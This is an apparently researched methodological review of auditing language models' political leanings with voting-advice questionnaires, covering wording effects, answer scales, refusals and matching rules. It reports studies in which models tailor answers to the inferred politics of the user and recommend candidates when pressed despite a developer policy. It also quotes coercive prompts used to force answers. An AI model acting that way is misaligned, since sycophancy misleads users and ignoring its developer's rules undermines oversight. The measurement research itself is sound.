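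The direction of the error depends on the questionnaire. Most of the political statements in the Political Compass Test lean right, so a respondent who always agrees looks right-wing if every statement counts equally. In European VAAs the error is in the opposite direction, because right-wing parties reject more of the statements. In simulations by Ceron and colleagues, a respondent that agreed with every statement matched left-wing and centre parties better, and one that disagreed with every statement matched right-wing parties better.

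Acquiescence can't have been strong in Utrecht. A user who tends to agree will accept both "allow cars" and "ban cars", which would make cars look more popular under the positive wording. The experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction. The researchers had also removed users who gave the same answer to every statement. Someone who tests a single model can't exclude its answers, so she has to design the questionnaire to detect acquiescence.

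A test can be arranged so that answers unrelated to its content cancel out. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) does this for the political compass by using permuted versions of the test, so that a model that ignores the propositions ends up near the centre. A central position then mainly means that the answers contain little political information, and reading it as moderation would be a mistake.

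Agreeing with a statement is also different from agreeing with the person who asks. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* kept the questions and answer options fixed and changed only who was asking, which could be a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican. A model that tailors its answers to a progressive will agree with a left-wing statement and disagree with its negation, so it passes a test for acquiescence even though its answers depend on who is asking.

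### ProbVAA

ProbVAA is still the fullest set of wording checks for language models. Ceron and colleagues built it from 239 statements in VAAs for elections between 2021 and 2023 in Poland, Hungary, Italy, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland. ChatGPT wrote three paraphrases of each statement, and native speakers wrote a negation, which adds a word such as "not", and a semantic opposite, which reverses the meaning without one. For example, if the original says that event organisers should be able to request a vaccination certificate, the negation says that they should not be able to, and the opposite says that they should be unable to. With the originals, this makes 1,434 sentences. The models received them in English translation, so the tests don't cover differences between languages.

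The researchers also varied the instruction around the statement. Three instructions asked for the model's own view ("Do you agree or disagree?"), and three asked it to classify the statement, for instance as "favorable" or "detrimental". Each instruction had two versions, with the labels in opposite orders. The researchers collected 30 answers per prompt and counted a stance as clear only if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of positive answers excluded both 0.45 and 0.55, which requires about 22 of the 30 answers to agree.

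The researchers counted a statement towards the model's political position only if the model took a clear stance on it, kept that stance when they paraphrased the statement or swapped the labels, and reversed it for both the negation and the semantic opposite.

For comparison, six students answered 50 of the original statements, along with one paraphrase, the negation and the opposite of each. The table shows Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if the answers to two versions always match, 0 if they match as often as expected by chance, and negative if they match less often than that. A perfectly consistent respondent who gave both answers equally often would score 1 on paraphrases and –1 on negations and opposites.

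| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Semantic opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | –0.11 | –0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | –0.10 | –0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | –0.30 | –0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | –0.36 | –0.34 |
| Six students | 0.90 | –0.69 | –0.65 |

The largest model, Llama 2 70B, did as well as the students on paraphrases but much worse on negations. If agreement and disagreement were equally common, a kappa of –0.36 would mean the model gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 32 per cent of the time. For the students, the figure would be about 16 per cent. Kappa doesn't show whether the model agreed with both or disagreed with both.

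Some of the students' inconsistencies may not be mistakes. Someone who likes a tax at its current level will reject both a proposal to raise it and a proposal to lower it. This view is coherent, but the answers look inconsistent if "agree" and "disagree" are the only options.

Responses also varied with the instruction. GPT-3.5 gave the same response under all six instructions for 83 per cent of the statements, Llama 2 70B for 75 per cent and Llama 2 7B for only 36 per cent.

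Even among the statements that passed every test, most of the models agreed with more than they rejected. Their closeness to left-wing parties could therefore have arisen only because those parties also agree often. To check, Ceron and colleagues looked separately at the statements that the models reliably rejected. Right-wing parties reject more statements, but the models were still closer to left-wing parties, so a tendency to agree can't be the whole explanation. For Llama 2 70B, the match with left-wing parties was about four times the match with right-wing ones.

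### Newer models

The models in the table are now several generations old. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tests four newer ones on the ProbVAA statements, two from Gemma 3 and two from Qwen 3. It keeps the negations and opposites and adds four rewrites that change the grammar but not the meaning. One puts the sentence in the passive, and another starts it with a phrase like "It is the vaccination certificate that". The models answered on a scale from 1 to 7, again 30 times per prompt.

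A flip occurs when a model takes a clear side on both versions of a statement and the two sides contradict each other. Depending on the rewrite, the smallest Gemma model, with 4 billion parameters, flipped on 3.5 to 27 per cent of the pairs, and the largest Qwen model, with 14 billion, flipped on 0 to 14.3 per cent. Changing a statement's grammar but not its meaning typically moved the small Gemma model's answer by 0.63 to 1.23 points. That is more than the effect of repeating the same prompt, which was under half a point, but less than the effect of switching to a different statement, which was over two points. All four models are small by the standards of 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to the leading systems.

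Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, report much steadier results. They gave seven models the Political Compass Test and two similar quizzes, 8Values and SapplyValues, with ten differently worded introductions. On the five axes they list, differences between models account for 90 to 98 per cent of the variation in scores, and differences between introductions account for 0.4 to 1.7 per cent.

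Wording may matter more than these percentages suggest. The researchers never changed the statements themselves, because they feared that rewording a standard test would make it invalid. Each score also combines dozens of answers, so flips in opposite directions can cancel out. And the introduction's share includes only effects that all seven models have in common. If an introduction moves one model to the left and another equally far to the right, it adds nothing to that share. Such effects are counted in the remainder, which is between 1.5 and 8 per cent, at least four times the introduction's share on every axis.

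The result also depends on what a study varies. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) kept the wording fixed and told the models to adopt different personas. Most of the variation came from the persona, and much less came from the model.

Rewording a prompt can change a model's individual answers without changing the overall pattern. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) asked models to vote on parliamentary motions and reworded the prompt. Smaller models sometimes switched sides, but the general pattern of agreement with the parties stayed the same under every rewording. In other cases, wording does affect the overall pattern. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), models simulated members of different political groups. Labelling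 the ends of the answer scale in words brought the differences between these groups closer to the human pattern in all six comparisons.

### Should researchers discard the answers that fail?

Ceron and colleagues calculate a model's political position only from statements that pass every test. This filter is sound for a claim about a single policy, since nobody should report that a model supports a carbon tax if it opposes the tax when the statement is reworded. They also argue that the filter makes the results more valid because, for every model except GPT-3.5, the remaining answers vary less between instructions. But removing unstable answers will usually make the rest look more stable, whether or not those answers represent the model's views as a whole.

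The filter can mislead readers about a model's overall position. Suppose a model has firm left-wing positions on 40 of 100 statements and firm right-wing positions on 10, and its answers to the other 50 depend on the wording. After filtering, 80 per cent of its positions are left-wing. The figure would be the same for a model with four firm left-wing positions, one firm right-wing position and 95 answers that depend on the wording.

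The filter also removes some views more often than others. A small change in wording can reverse a mild preference more easily than a strong one, and a model that prefers the status quo can fail the semantic-opposite test by rejecting both a statement and its opposite. The remaining answers will therefore tend to make a model look more decided than it is. The filter also leaves different statements for different models, which makes the models harder to compare. Ceron and colleagues address part of this problem by marking policy areas in which a model gave fewer than six reliable answers on average.

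Huang and colleagues' flip rates have a similar weakness, because they leave out any pair in which one answer is unclear. The smaller Gemma model took a clear side almost every time, but the larger one did so only slightly more than half the time. The larger model's lower flip rate therefore comes from a smaller and probably easier set of statements. Grammar did move its answers less, by 0.53 to 0.92 points. But its answers also varied less between statements, and relative to that variation, grammar mattered about as much as it did for the smaller model.

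Researchers can avoid discarding statements by combining the answers to a statement and its negation. Suppose a model agrees with a statement in 90 per cent of the draws and with its negation in 50 per cent. Rejecting the negation counts as support for the original, so support is 90 per cent on one version and 50 per cent on the other, or 70 per cent on average. The tendency to agree has added 20 points to the rate of agreement with each version. This calculation assumes that the tendency is equally strong for both versions and that the negation is an exact opposite. A model that always agrees would get 50 per cent on every statement, which correctly indicates no preference. A study that reports this average should also report how many statements failed a test, so that readers can tell a model with moderate views from one whose answers depend on the wording.

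## Answer scales, middle options and refusals

Voters who understand a statement still have to fit their opinion into the options on offer. These options differed widely between voting advice applications at the 2012 Dutch election, as Rosema and Louwerse describe in *Response Scales in Voting Advice Applications* (2016). StemWijzer offered "agree", "disagree" and "neither". Stemmentracker, from the same organisation, had only "in favor" and "against". Kieskompas had five options, from "fully agree" to "fully disagree", and a separate "no opinion" option. Kieswijzer 2012 listed three or four alternative policies under each statement. In Flanders, users of De Stem van Vlaanderen answered by moving a slider on a 101-point scale from 0 to 100.

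The points between the two ends of an answer scale can mean different things. A town either builds a road or doesn't, so "agree" and "fully agree" can only differ in how strongly someone wants it. With taxes, "somewhat higher" and "much higher" are different policies. A matching rule based on distance treats both cases alike, so it places a lukewarm supporter of the road apart from an enthusiastic party, although both want it built. Vox Pop Labs, a company that builds VAAs, uses the milder answers in a third way, for parties that attach conditions to their position or address only part of the statement.

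### What a middle answer means

The middle option is even more ambiguous. In *'Neither Agree, Nor Disagree'* (2012), Baka, Figgou and Triga asked 71 users of the Greek application Helpmevote to explain their middle answers. Some didn't know enough about the issue, some were torn, and others rejected an assumption in the statement. Vox Pop Labs codes a party as neutral if it has no consistent argument, avoids taking a position or mentions the issue only indirectly. On questions about spending, the middle answer can also mean "as much as now". A matching rule that scores identical answers as full agreement would therefore count a torn voter and an evasive party as agreeing.

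Leaving out the middle option can make answers less valid. Rosema and Louwerse cite a study of how people place themselves between left and right, in which an 11-point scale, which has a midpoint, gave more valid answers than a 10-point scale. Some people apparently see themselves in the centre, and their answers become less stable if they have to pick a side. People also choose a midpoint more often when it is labelled "neutral" than when it is labelled "no opinion".

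Researchers who adapt a VAA for language models sometimes remove its distinction between a neutral answer and a skipped statement. The Wahl-O-Mat lets voters choose "neutral" or skip the statement, but the prompt in *Large Means Left* allowed only "Yes", "Neutral" or "No". If a model was trained not to take sides on a subject, "Neutral" was the only answer consistent with both its training and the prompt, but it was also the answer for a balanced view.

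### What happens when the scale gets shorter

Rosema and Louwerse tested the effect of scale length with data from De Stem Van, a VAA for the 2014 Dutch local elections. Users and parties moved a slider for each of 25 or 26 statements, and the software recorded its position as a number from 0 to 100. The researchers received answers from 2,500 randomly selected users in each of three municipalities. They removed anyone who had pushed the slider close to one end for more than 90 per cent of the statements, because that was the fastest way to click through to the result. This left 7,318 users.

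They then converted users' and parties' answers to ten shorter scales. On the two-point scale, for example, everything from 0 to 50 became one answer and everything from 51 to 100 the other. For each scale, they recalculated the straight-line distance between every user and every party. The table compares some of the results with those from the original 101-point scale.

| Points on the scale | Users who keep the same best match (%) | Correlation with the original distances |
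|---|---|---|
| 11 | 89 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 86 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 73 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 71 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 49 | 0.61 |

On a three-point scale, which StemWijzer uses, more than a third of users would have seen a different party at the top. The figures for the shortest scales may understate such changes, because the researchers counted any overlap between parties tied for first place as the same match, and ties are more likely on a short scale.

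At five points the correlation is still 0.95, although more than a quarter of users get a new best match. The correlation reflects the distances of all users to all parties, while the best match depends on the gap between the first party and the second. Suppose a user is 30 units from one party, 31 from another and at least 60 from the rest. If rounding changes the first two distances to 31 and 30, the correlation hardly changes, but the second party becomes the best match. This is why Rosema and Louwerse advise VAA makers to show a short list of parties instead of a single winner.

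Changing the answer scale affected users with moderate answers more. The correlation between results on different scales was below 0.8 on average for the most moderate users and above 0.9 for the most extreme. A slider answer of 100 is at the end of every scale, but answers of 50 and 51 fall on opposite sides of a two-point scale.

The original scale isn't necessarily the most accurate. Few people can say why they chose 62 and not 65, and Rosema and Louwerse cite earlier research in which answers became less reliable when people had more than about ten options. For some of the users whose match changed, the original match may have depended on noise.

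Recoding also captures only the loss of precision, which Rosema and Louwerse call the mechanical effect. Nobody in the study saw a shorter scale, so a user who put the slider at 45 counts as neutral on the three-point scale but might have chosen "disagree" if shown that scale. Rosema and Louwerse call such changes psychological effects and regard their figures as a minimum. Their data also can't show how people use a ready-made middle option, because the slider started in the middle and users had to move it before they could continue. This may be why scales with and without a midpoint gave similar results.

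The made-up example with five statements and three parties shows how far a shorter scale can change a ranking. On the five-point scale, party C matched the user on only one statement and ranked last. If 1 and 2 become "disagree", 3 becomes "neutral", and 4 and 5 become "agree", party C matches the user on all five statements and ranks first, while party A still has four matches and party B three. Party C is the better match if 4 and 5 differ only in strength, but if they stand for different policies, the shorter scale has hidden four real disagreements.

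Scale length can also decide whether a language model looks moderate. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, the largest Gemma 3 model chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" for about 60 per cent of the propositions in the Political Compass Test. When the researchers told it to answer as a centrist, that share fell to between 21 and 26 per cent, but whether it agreed or disagreed changed much less. On a scale with only "agree" and "disagree", the model's answers as a centrist would have looked much like its original ones.

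### Forcing a model to choose

Many chatbots won't pick any of the Political Compass Test's four options unless they are told to. In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues tested how much requiring a choice affects the results. They first gave ten models the propositions and the options without telling them to choose. Two versions of Mistral 7B picked exactly one option for 76 and 71 per cent of the propositions, more than any other model. Three of the four GPT models never did so, and the fourth did so once.

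The researchers then read 100 of the replies that didn't pick an option. In 95, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. Only 6 refused to provide any answer. The models therefore often discussed the issue, but in a form the test could not score.

Next, the researchers added increasingly forceful demands to the prompt. The mildest was an instruction to answer only with the label of an option, and the most extreme was a warning that otherwise the user would lose their job and a grandmother would die. The GPT-4 models still almost never chose an option, while the GPT-3.5 models chose one at least 81 per cent of the time. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped choosing when the prompt mentioned harm. The wording of the demand therefore partly determines which models a study can score.

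For the two most compliant models, GPT-3.5 and a version of Mistral 7B, Röttger and colleagues also varied the opening question, for example by asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 14. They then asked for free text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 propositions that it had mostly agreed with when choosing from the list, and Mistral with 23. No proposition moved from disagreement to agreement. This could mean that the list encourages agreement, that writing encourages disagreement, or both.

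All ten models are now obsolete, but newer studies have tested parts of this result. *Navigating the digital spectrum* compared two formats with Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. The model either chose an option directly or wrote an answer first and then chose the option that fitted it. When the Qwen models reasoned at length before writing, they scored 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian than when they chose directly, on axes from –10 to 10. Without the lengthy reasoning, the shift across both families was about 0.7 points on each axis and may have been due to chance. These figures are rough because only 12 prompts per model were the same in both formats.

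The newer models also give different answers when they write first, but the change isn't always in the same direction as in the older models. In the 2024 experiment, most changes on economic propositions were to the right, while the Qwen models moved left. In both experiments, answers shifted towards the libertarian end. A researcher therefore can't predict what a model will write by applying a standard correction to its multiple-choice score.

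*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) moved further from the questionnaire by having eight models role-play 20 scenarios that developed over several turns. At the effect's peak, models strongly expressed about 0.75 more of the ten values than they did when asked direct political questions. However, the later turns were more sensitive to paraphrasing, so a more realistic format does not guarantee a more reliable measurement.

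*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends fixed answer options as consistent and practical for an experiment with millions of answers. This is a good reason to use them when comparing many models or prompts within one format, but it doesn't show that the result would hold in free text.

A forced answer also shows what a persistent user might get. OpenAI announced in 2024 that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even if users asked, yet the models tested in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) usually recommended a party or candidate when pressed. Reporting such an answer as the model's default would be a mistake, though, because by default the models did not choose.

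### The order of the options

Language models can favour an option because of its place in the list or the letter in front of it. *Navigating the digital spectrum* calculates that a model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would land 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end of the Political Compass Test and exactly in the centre of its economic axis. To cancel out this bias, the researchers reversed the order of the answers, the order of the letters, or both, and averaged the results.

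In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the order of the options moved the average answer of models based on Phi-3-mini by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is almost one step on a five-point scale. To deal with this, the researchers reversed the options in half of the samples. Phi-3-mini is a small model, and option order generally has only a modest effect on people.

Many newer models give steadier answers. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) asked several recent models each question 33 times, 21 times with the options in one order and 12 times in the other. All 33 answers were the same for 83 per cent of model-question pairs. But in a later part of the study, GPT-5 mini favoured the last option by up to 23 percentage points when it had to answer yes or no, and the first option by 16 points when it restated its answer freely. Since the direction of the bias can depend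 on the format, researchers have to vary the order in every format they use.

### Recording the answer

A researcher can let a model write its answer, or read off the probabilities of the possible answers before the model writes anything. *Navigating the digital spectrum* mostly used the second method, rescaling the probabilities of the four answer labels to add up to 100 per cent. This avoids random draws and leaves no text to interpret, but it can hide a refusal.

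Suppose that a model has a 3 per cent probability of starting its answer with the label for "agree", 1 per cent for "disagree", and 96 per cent for "As an AI". If the researcher rescales the two label probabilities to sum to 100 per cent, the recorded result is 75 per cent agreement, although the model would almost certainly have written that it has no opinion. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) warns that treating such rescaled probabilities as equivalent to the distribution of answers in a human survey is an assumption. Earlier research cited in *Survey Response Generation* (2025) found that a model's most probable first token often didn't match its open-ended answer.

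The researcher also has to decide whether to keep one answer per statement or the full distribution of answers. If a model chooses the left-wing answer to each of 20 statements 55 per cent of the time, keeping only its most probable answers gives 20 left-wing answers out of 20, which suggests a committed left-winger. The average over many draws is 11 out of 20, which suggests a respondent close to the centre.

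Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that generation settings such as temperature had little effect on the scores, while the phrasing of the prompt had a significant one. But a low temperature can make a model look more stable than it is. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, lowering the temperature made the larger models' answers vary less for any one prompt but more between slightly different prompts, and the total variation stayed about the same.

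Balanced answers and opposing answers can produce the same average. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, asked six models to write texts about 97 propositions from three Swedish VAAs and ten of their own. Grok 4.3 wrote 12 texts in favour of introducing a third legal gender in Sweden, 25 neutral ones and 37 against, and refused three times. Its average position was –0.46 on a scale from –2 to 2. The temperature was zero, so the differences came from the writing tasks and not from random sampling.

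GPT, by contrast, wrote neutral texts in at least half of its responses on 77 of the 107 propositions. A model that always writes balanced texts and one that writes equal numbers for and against would both score zero, but their users would read very different texts. Similarly, the smallest Gemma model in *Navigating the digital spectrum* scored near the centre of the political compass, even though almost 80 per cent of its answers were "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". These answers cancelled out because their direction was no more consistent than chance.

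### Refusals as results

When a voter skips a statement, the Wahl-O-Mat leaves it out of the match. The voter may not understand the statement or may not care about it, and loses little either way. A language model's refusal, however, can result from a company's decision about what its product should say. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), additional training reduced a model's refusals from 4 per cent to zero on a test of political even-handedness. On the same test, GPT-5.5 refused 1 per cent of the time and Grok 4.3 refused 10 per cent.

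Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested whether AI systems are more reluctant to take sides on some subjects than on others. In 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, a user asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to give a view in 92 per cent of its answers about abortion but only 1 per cent of those about pineapple on pizza. For Grok 4.3 the figures were 85 and 1 per cent. GPT-5.5 declined 7 per cent of the time on abortion and never on pizza.

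Timoneda concludes that the systems hold back on politics as a matter of policy, not because they lack the ability to answer. This is convincing for Claude and Grok, but less clear for Mistral's system, which declined 78 per cent of the time on abortion but also 58 per cent on pizza.

Refusal rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers define refusals differently. Timoneda counts a response that describes both sides of an issue and endorses neither as a refusal. Röttger and colleagues counted it as an invalid answer, and Bruinsma and colleagues would count it as a neutral text. This helps explain why Bruinsma and colleagues found refusals in only 0.9 per cent of responses, though they also asked for help with writing rather than for the model's own view. DeepSeek returned 1,720 blank responses in the Swedish study, nearly all because it reached the length limit, and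 the researchers treated these as missing rather than as refusals.

Refusals are also unevenly distributed. In Timoneda's experiment, Claude gave a view on abortion in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3 per cent of those to everyone else. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) reports that Claude 3 Haiku declined to make predictions about Kamala Harris but not about Donald Trump. Leaving out refusals can therefore change which users, politicians or issues a score represents.

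### How to score a refusal

Researchers treat refusals in different ways. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* counted them as neutral when it compared a chatbot's account of party positions with the Wahl-O-Mat. Bruinsma and colleagues left them out of a model's position and reported them separately, while Barmettler excluded four models that refused more than a quarter of the smartvote questions. A study that divides the number of statements a model supports by the number it was asked about in effect counts refusals as disagreement.

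A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model receives ten statements, answers six and refuses four. Of the six it answers, it agrees with party P on five and disagrees on one, and it agrees with party Q on three and disagrees on three. P agrees with all four refused statements, and Q disagrees with all four. The table uses bpb's rule for the Wahl-O-Mat, which gives a neutral answer one of two possible points when the party takes a side.

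| How the researcher codes the four refusals | Match with party P | Match with party Q |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 10 of 12 points (83%) | 6 of 12 points (50%) |
| Neutral | 14 of 20 points (70%) | 10 of 20 points (50%) |
| Disagree | 10 of 20 points (50%) | 14 of 20 points (70%) |

The model's answers are the same in every row, but the last row puts a different party first. Coding refusals as neutral, which may seem cautious, moves the match towards 50 per cent whenever the party has taken a side. If the party is neutral too, the refusal scores the full two points. A model that refused every statement would therefore match best with the party that was neutral most often.

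Timoneda's results for DeepSeek show the same problem in real data. On a scale from 0 (abortion should always be illegal) to 10 (always legal), DeepSeek's answers averaged 0.1 for strongly conservative users and 8.2 for users at the other extreme. But it declined to give a view 76 per cent of the time, and if each refusal is counted as a 5, it appears fairly moderate with all users.

Another way to deal with refusals is to calculate the range of results that would have been possible if the model had answered. In the example, party P's match could be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent. Timoneda calculated this range for the effect of the user's politics on answers about abortion. The effect is the number of points by which the answer moves towards the user's side with each step on a five-step scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. For GPT-5.5 the estimate was 0.79 and the worst-case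 range was 0.32 to 1.08, so its answers moved towards the user's side whatever it would have said instead of refusing. DeepSeek's estimate was almost twice as large, at 1.53, but its range was –2.04 to 2.76, so the effect could be in either direction.

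## Turning answers into a match or a position on a map

Once every answer has a number, a VAA has to combine thirty or more comparisons into one score per party. Different matching rules can give the same voter a different best match. Some VAAs also place the voter and the parties on a map, which requires combining the statements into a few dimensions.

### Four matching rules

Let u be the user's answer to a statement and p the party's answer, both on a scale from 1 to 5. The simplest rule, exact agreement, counts the statements on which u = p.

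City-block distance adds up the differences, ignoring plus and minus signs, ∑|u − p|. The name comes from walking through a city with a grid of streets, where you can't cut across blocks. The point systems of StemWijzer and the Wahl-O-Mat are versions of this rule, and smartvote now uses it too.

Euclidean distance, √∑(u − p)², is the length of a straight line between two points. Because it squares each difference before adding them, one difference of 4 counts as much as sixteen differences of 1.

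The directional rule multiplies the user's and the party's distances from the midpoint of the scale, then adds up the products: ∑(u − 3)(p − 3). Each product is positive if user and party are on the same side, negative if they are on opposite sides, and zero if either is neutral. Rosema and Louwerse explain that the rule comes from a theory of voting that Rabinowitz and Macdonald published in 1989. A high score means a good match, whereas under the two distance rules a low score does.

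The made-up example with five statements gives a different result under almost every rule. The user answered 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1. The best score in each column is in bold.

| | Answers | Identical answers | City-block distance | Euclidean distance | Directional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 4, 4, 2, 2, 5 | **4** | 4 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Party B | 4, 4, 2, 3, 3 | 3 | **3** | 2.24 | 3 |
| Party C | 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 4 | **2.00** | **12** |

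Party A differs from the user on only one statement, but by the full length of the scale. City-block distance counts this as 4, the same as party C's four differences of 1. Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, which is 4 for A and 2 for C. Under the directional rule, A earns one point on each of the first four statements and loses four points on the last, for a total of 0.

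The percentages that users see also depend on the rule. If 100 per cent means identical answers and 0 per cent means the greatest possible distance, party A is an 80 per cent match by city-block distance and a 55 per cent match by Euclidean distance. Smartvote changed its formula in 2025, so a language model's smartvote percentages from before the change are not comparable with later ones, even if the model's answers stayed the same.

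### When the choice of rule matters

If users and parties can only agree or disagree, every disagreement is the same size, so all four rules rank the parties in the same order. On a three-point scale like StemWijzer's, the city-block and directional rules differ only on statements where the user is neutral. The city-block rule places the user closer to parties that are also neutral, while the directional rule adds nothing to any party's score. The choice between these two rules therefore matters for a chatbot that often answers "neutral".

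On longer scales, the directional rule favours parties with strong positions. In the example, a party that gave the same answers as the user would score only 8, four points less than party C. That result is strange if 4 and 5 stand for different policies, because the user would be matched with a party that wants to go further than she does. It makes more sense if 4 and 5 differ only in strength.

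Suppose a language model answers 4 to every statement, one party answers 5 to all of them and another answers 3. The two parties tie under both distance rules. Under the directional rule, the first party wins and the second scores zero. A report that the model is "closest" to the first party would depend entirely on the choice of rule.

Most VAAs rely on distance. In *Matching voters to parties*, Wagner and Ruusuvirta (2012) also found some directional elements in them, and elements of a theory in which voters care about some issues more than others.

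Makers also have to decide how many dimensions to use when measuring the distance. StemWijzer compares the answers statement by statement, treating each of its thirty statements as a separate dimension. Other VAAs first combine the statements into two or more broader dimensions. Louwerse and Rosema pointed out in a conference paper that makers choose implicitly even when their VAA shows no map. In the published version, *The design effects of voting advice applications* (2014), they recalculated the advice for real StemWijzer users and found that a majority would have got different advice under another spatial model. How often each party came first also depended strongly on the method.

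That result shows how much the method matters, but not which method is best. *Matching voters with political parties and candidates* (Mendez, 2012) tested four rules on data from VAA users. According to Rosema and Louwerse, the directional rule was slightly better than Euclidean distance at identifying the party users preferred. The better rule may also vary between countries. Mendez's conference abstract *Modelling Proximity Versus Directional Logic in VAAs* cites research in which distance works best in less polarised party systems and the directional rule in more polarised ones.

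Rosema and Louwerse object that a VAA is supposed to show voters how well each party fits their opinions on policy, not predict how they already want to vote. A voter may prefer a party out of habit or because of its leader, so a rule that predicts this preference well may not be the one that compares policies best.

Mendez also devised a hybrid rule, halfway between the distance and directional approaches, with scores from –100 to 100. Bruinsma's doctoral thesis, *Empowering Citizens in the Digital Age*, used it to test whether the wording of a statement affects the match, a question the Utrecht experiment had left open. Users of a Dutch VAA saw either a positive or a negative version of a statement, such as that the Netherlands should remain in the EU or that it should leave. When one statement was added to a set of 13 others, reversing it changed the average match with a party by at most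 about 5.5 points on the 200-point scale. Repeating the analysis with three other rules made no significant difference. However, an average effect like this can be stable across rules even when the choice of rule changes which party comes first for an individual user.

A language model has no vote, so Mendez's test can't show which rule suits it. Researchers can calculate the model's match with each party under several rules and report whether the order of the parties changes. If they publish the model's answer to every statement, others can run the same calculations.

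### From thirty statements to two axes

Kieskompas and its sister applications in other countries show users a map, usually with an economic left-right axis and a progressive-conservative one. According to *Spatial Models in Voting Advice Applications* (Otjes and Louwerse, 2014), the makers assign each of about thirty statements to an axis by subject, without checking how voters or parties answer it. They also decide which answer counts as left-wing or progressive, and reverse the scores where necessary. A party's position on an axis is the average of its answers to the statements on that axis. The map doesn't name a best match, but its layout encourages users to look for the nearest party.

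An average can also hide opposing answers here. Someone who answers 5 and 1 to two statements on the same axis gets the same position as someone who answers 3 to both. This does little harm if hardly anyone answers 5 and 1, because a position of 3 then nearly always means the same thing. The answers to the statements on an axis therefore have to be consistent enough with each other to be added up, a property called scalability.

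A common measure of scalability is Loevinger's H, which takes into account that some statements are harder to agree with than others. *Spatial maps in voting advice applications* (Germann, Mendez and colleagues, 2014) provides an example from Swiss smartvote users. In 2007, 79 per cent of these users supported an open foreign policy, but only 44.7 per cent supported joining the EU. If both statements measure openness to the world, people who want to join the EU should also want an open foreign policy. Supporting EU membership but not an open foreign policy is a Guttman error, which means accepting the harder statement and rejecting the easier one.

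If the two answers were unrelated, 44.7 per cent of the 21 per cent who reject an open foreign policy would still want to join the EU. That would be 9.4 per cent of all users. H compares the actual errors with this figure:

H = 1 − (observed errors ÷ errors expected by chance)

If nobody made the error, H would be 1. If 4.7 per cent did, it would be 0.5, and if 9.4 per cent did, it would be 0. A negative H means more errors than chance would produce, often because somebody has scored a statement in the wrong direction. To calculate H for a whole axis, researchers total the observed errors and the expected errors separately across all pairs of statements before dividing. By convention, a usable scale needs an H of at least 0.3, and 0.5 or more is strong.

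Otjes and Louwerse calculated H from the parties' answers in ten countries. For the left-right axis, H was at least 0.3 in every country and averaged 0.55, with a high of 0.77 in Sweden. For the progressive-conservative axis, it averaged only 0.29 and was slightly negative in Tunisia.

Some statements were on the wrong side of an axis. The Belgian version counted support for free speech, even when it is discriminatory, as progressive, but the parties that supported it most, such as the far-right Vlaams Belang, were otherwise conservative. Other statements didn't fit the axis. In the Netherlands, GreenLeft and Labour supported welfare state reforms that the right-wing Freedom Party opposed, so statements about the pension age and unemployment benefit did not separate left from right.

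Otjes and Louwerse also used a program to group the statements by the parties' answers. In Canada, 27 of the 30 statements fitted on a single axis. Egypt was the only country where the result resembled the makers' two axes. In *Design challenges in cross-national VAAs* (2012), Louwerse and Otjes had already found that the scales of the EU Profiler, a VAA for the 2009 European election, worked better in Western Europe than in Central and Eastern Europe.

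These results come from very few respondents, however. Most VAAs cover only five to ten parties, as Germann and colleagues point out, so one party's unusual answers can change H considerably.

### Rebuilding the axes from users' answers

There are far more users than parties, so Germann and colleagues propose testing the axes on users' answers. In their method, dynamic scale validation, the makers wait for the first 2,000 to 5,000 users, remove careless or repeated entries, and calculate H. If an axis fails, they regroup the statements and use the new map for all later users.

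The researchers simulated this with smartvote's 2007 map, using answers from 3,872 people who had filled in the questionnaire at least a month before the election. H was 0.25 for the left-right axis and 0.12 for the liberal-conservative one, so both failed. Yet their reliability was about 0.9 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A long list of statements can produce a fairly stable total even if it mixes several different things, so high reliability doesn't show that an axis measures what it is named after.

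Regrouping the statements produced an economic axis with ten statements and a cultural axis with 17. The economic axis had an H value of 0.37 among the early users and 0.32 among the later ones, and the cultural axis had 0.42 and 0.38. All four values are above the minimum but not strong. On the new map, 42 per cent of later users would have had a different nearest party, and the share closest to the Green Liberals fell from 23 to 13 per cent. Smartvote's main recommendations weren't affected, because they don't come from the map. Since 2011, smartvote has checked its map against candidates' answers.

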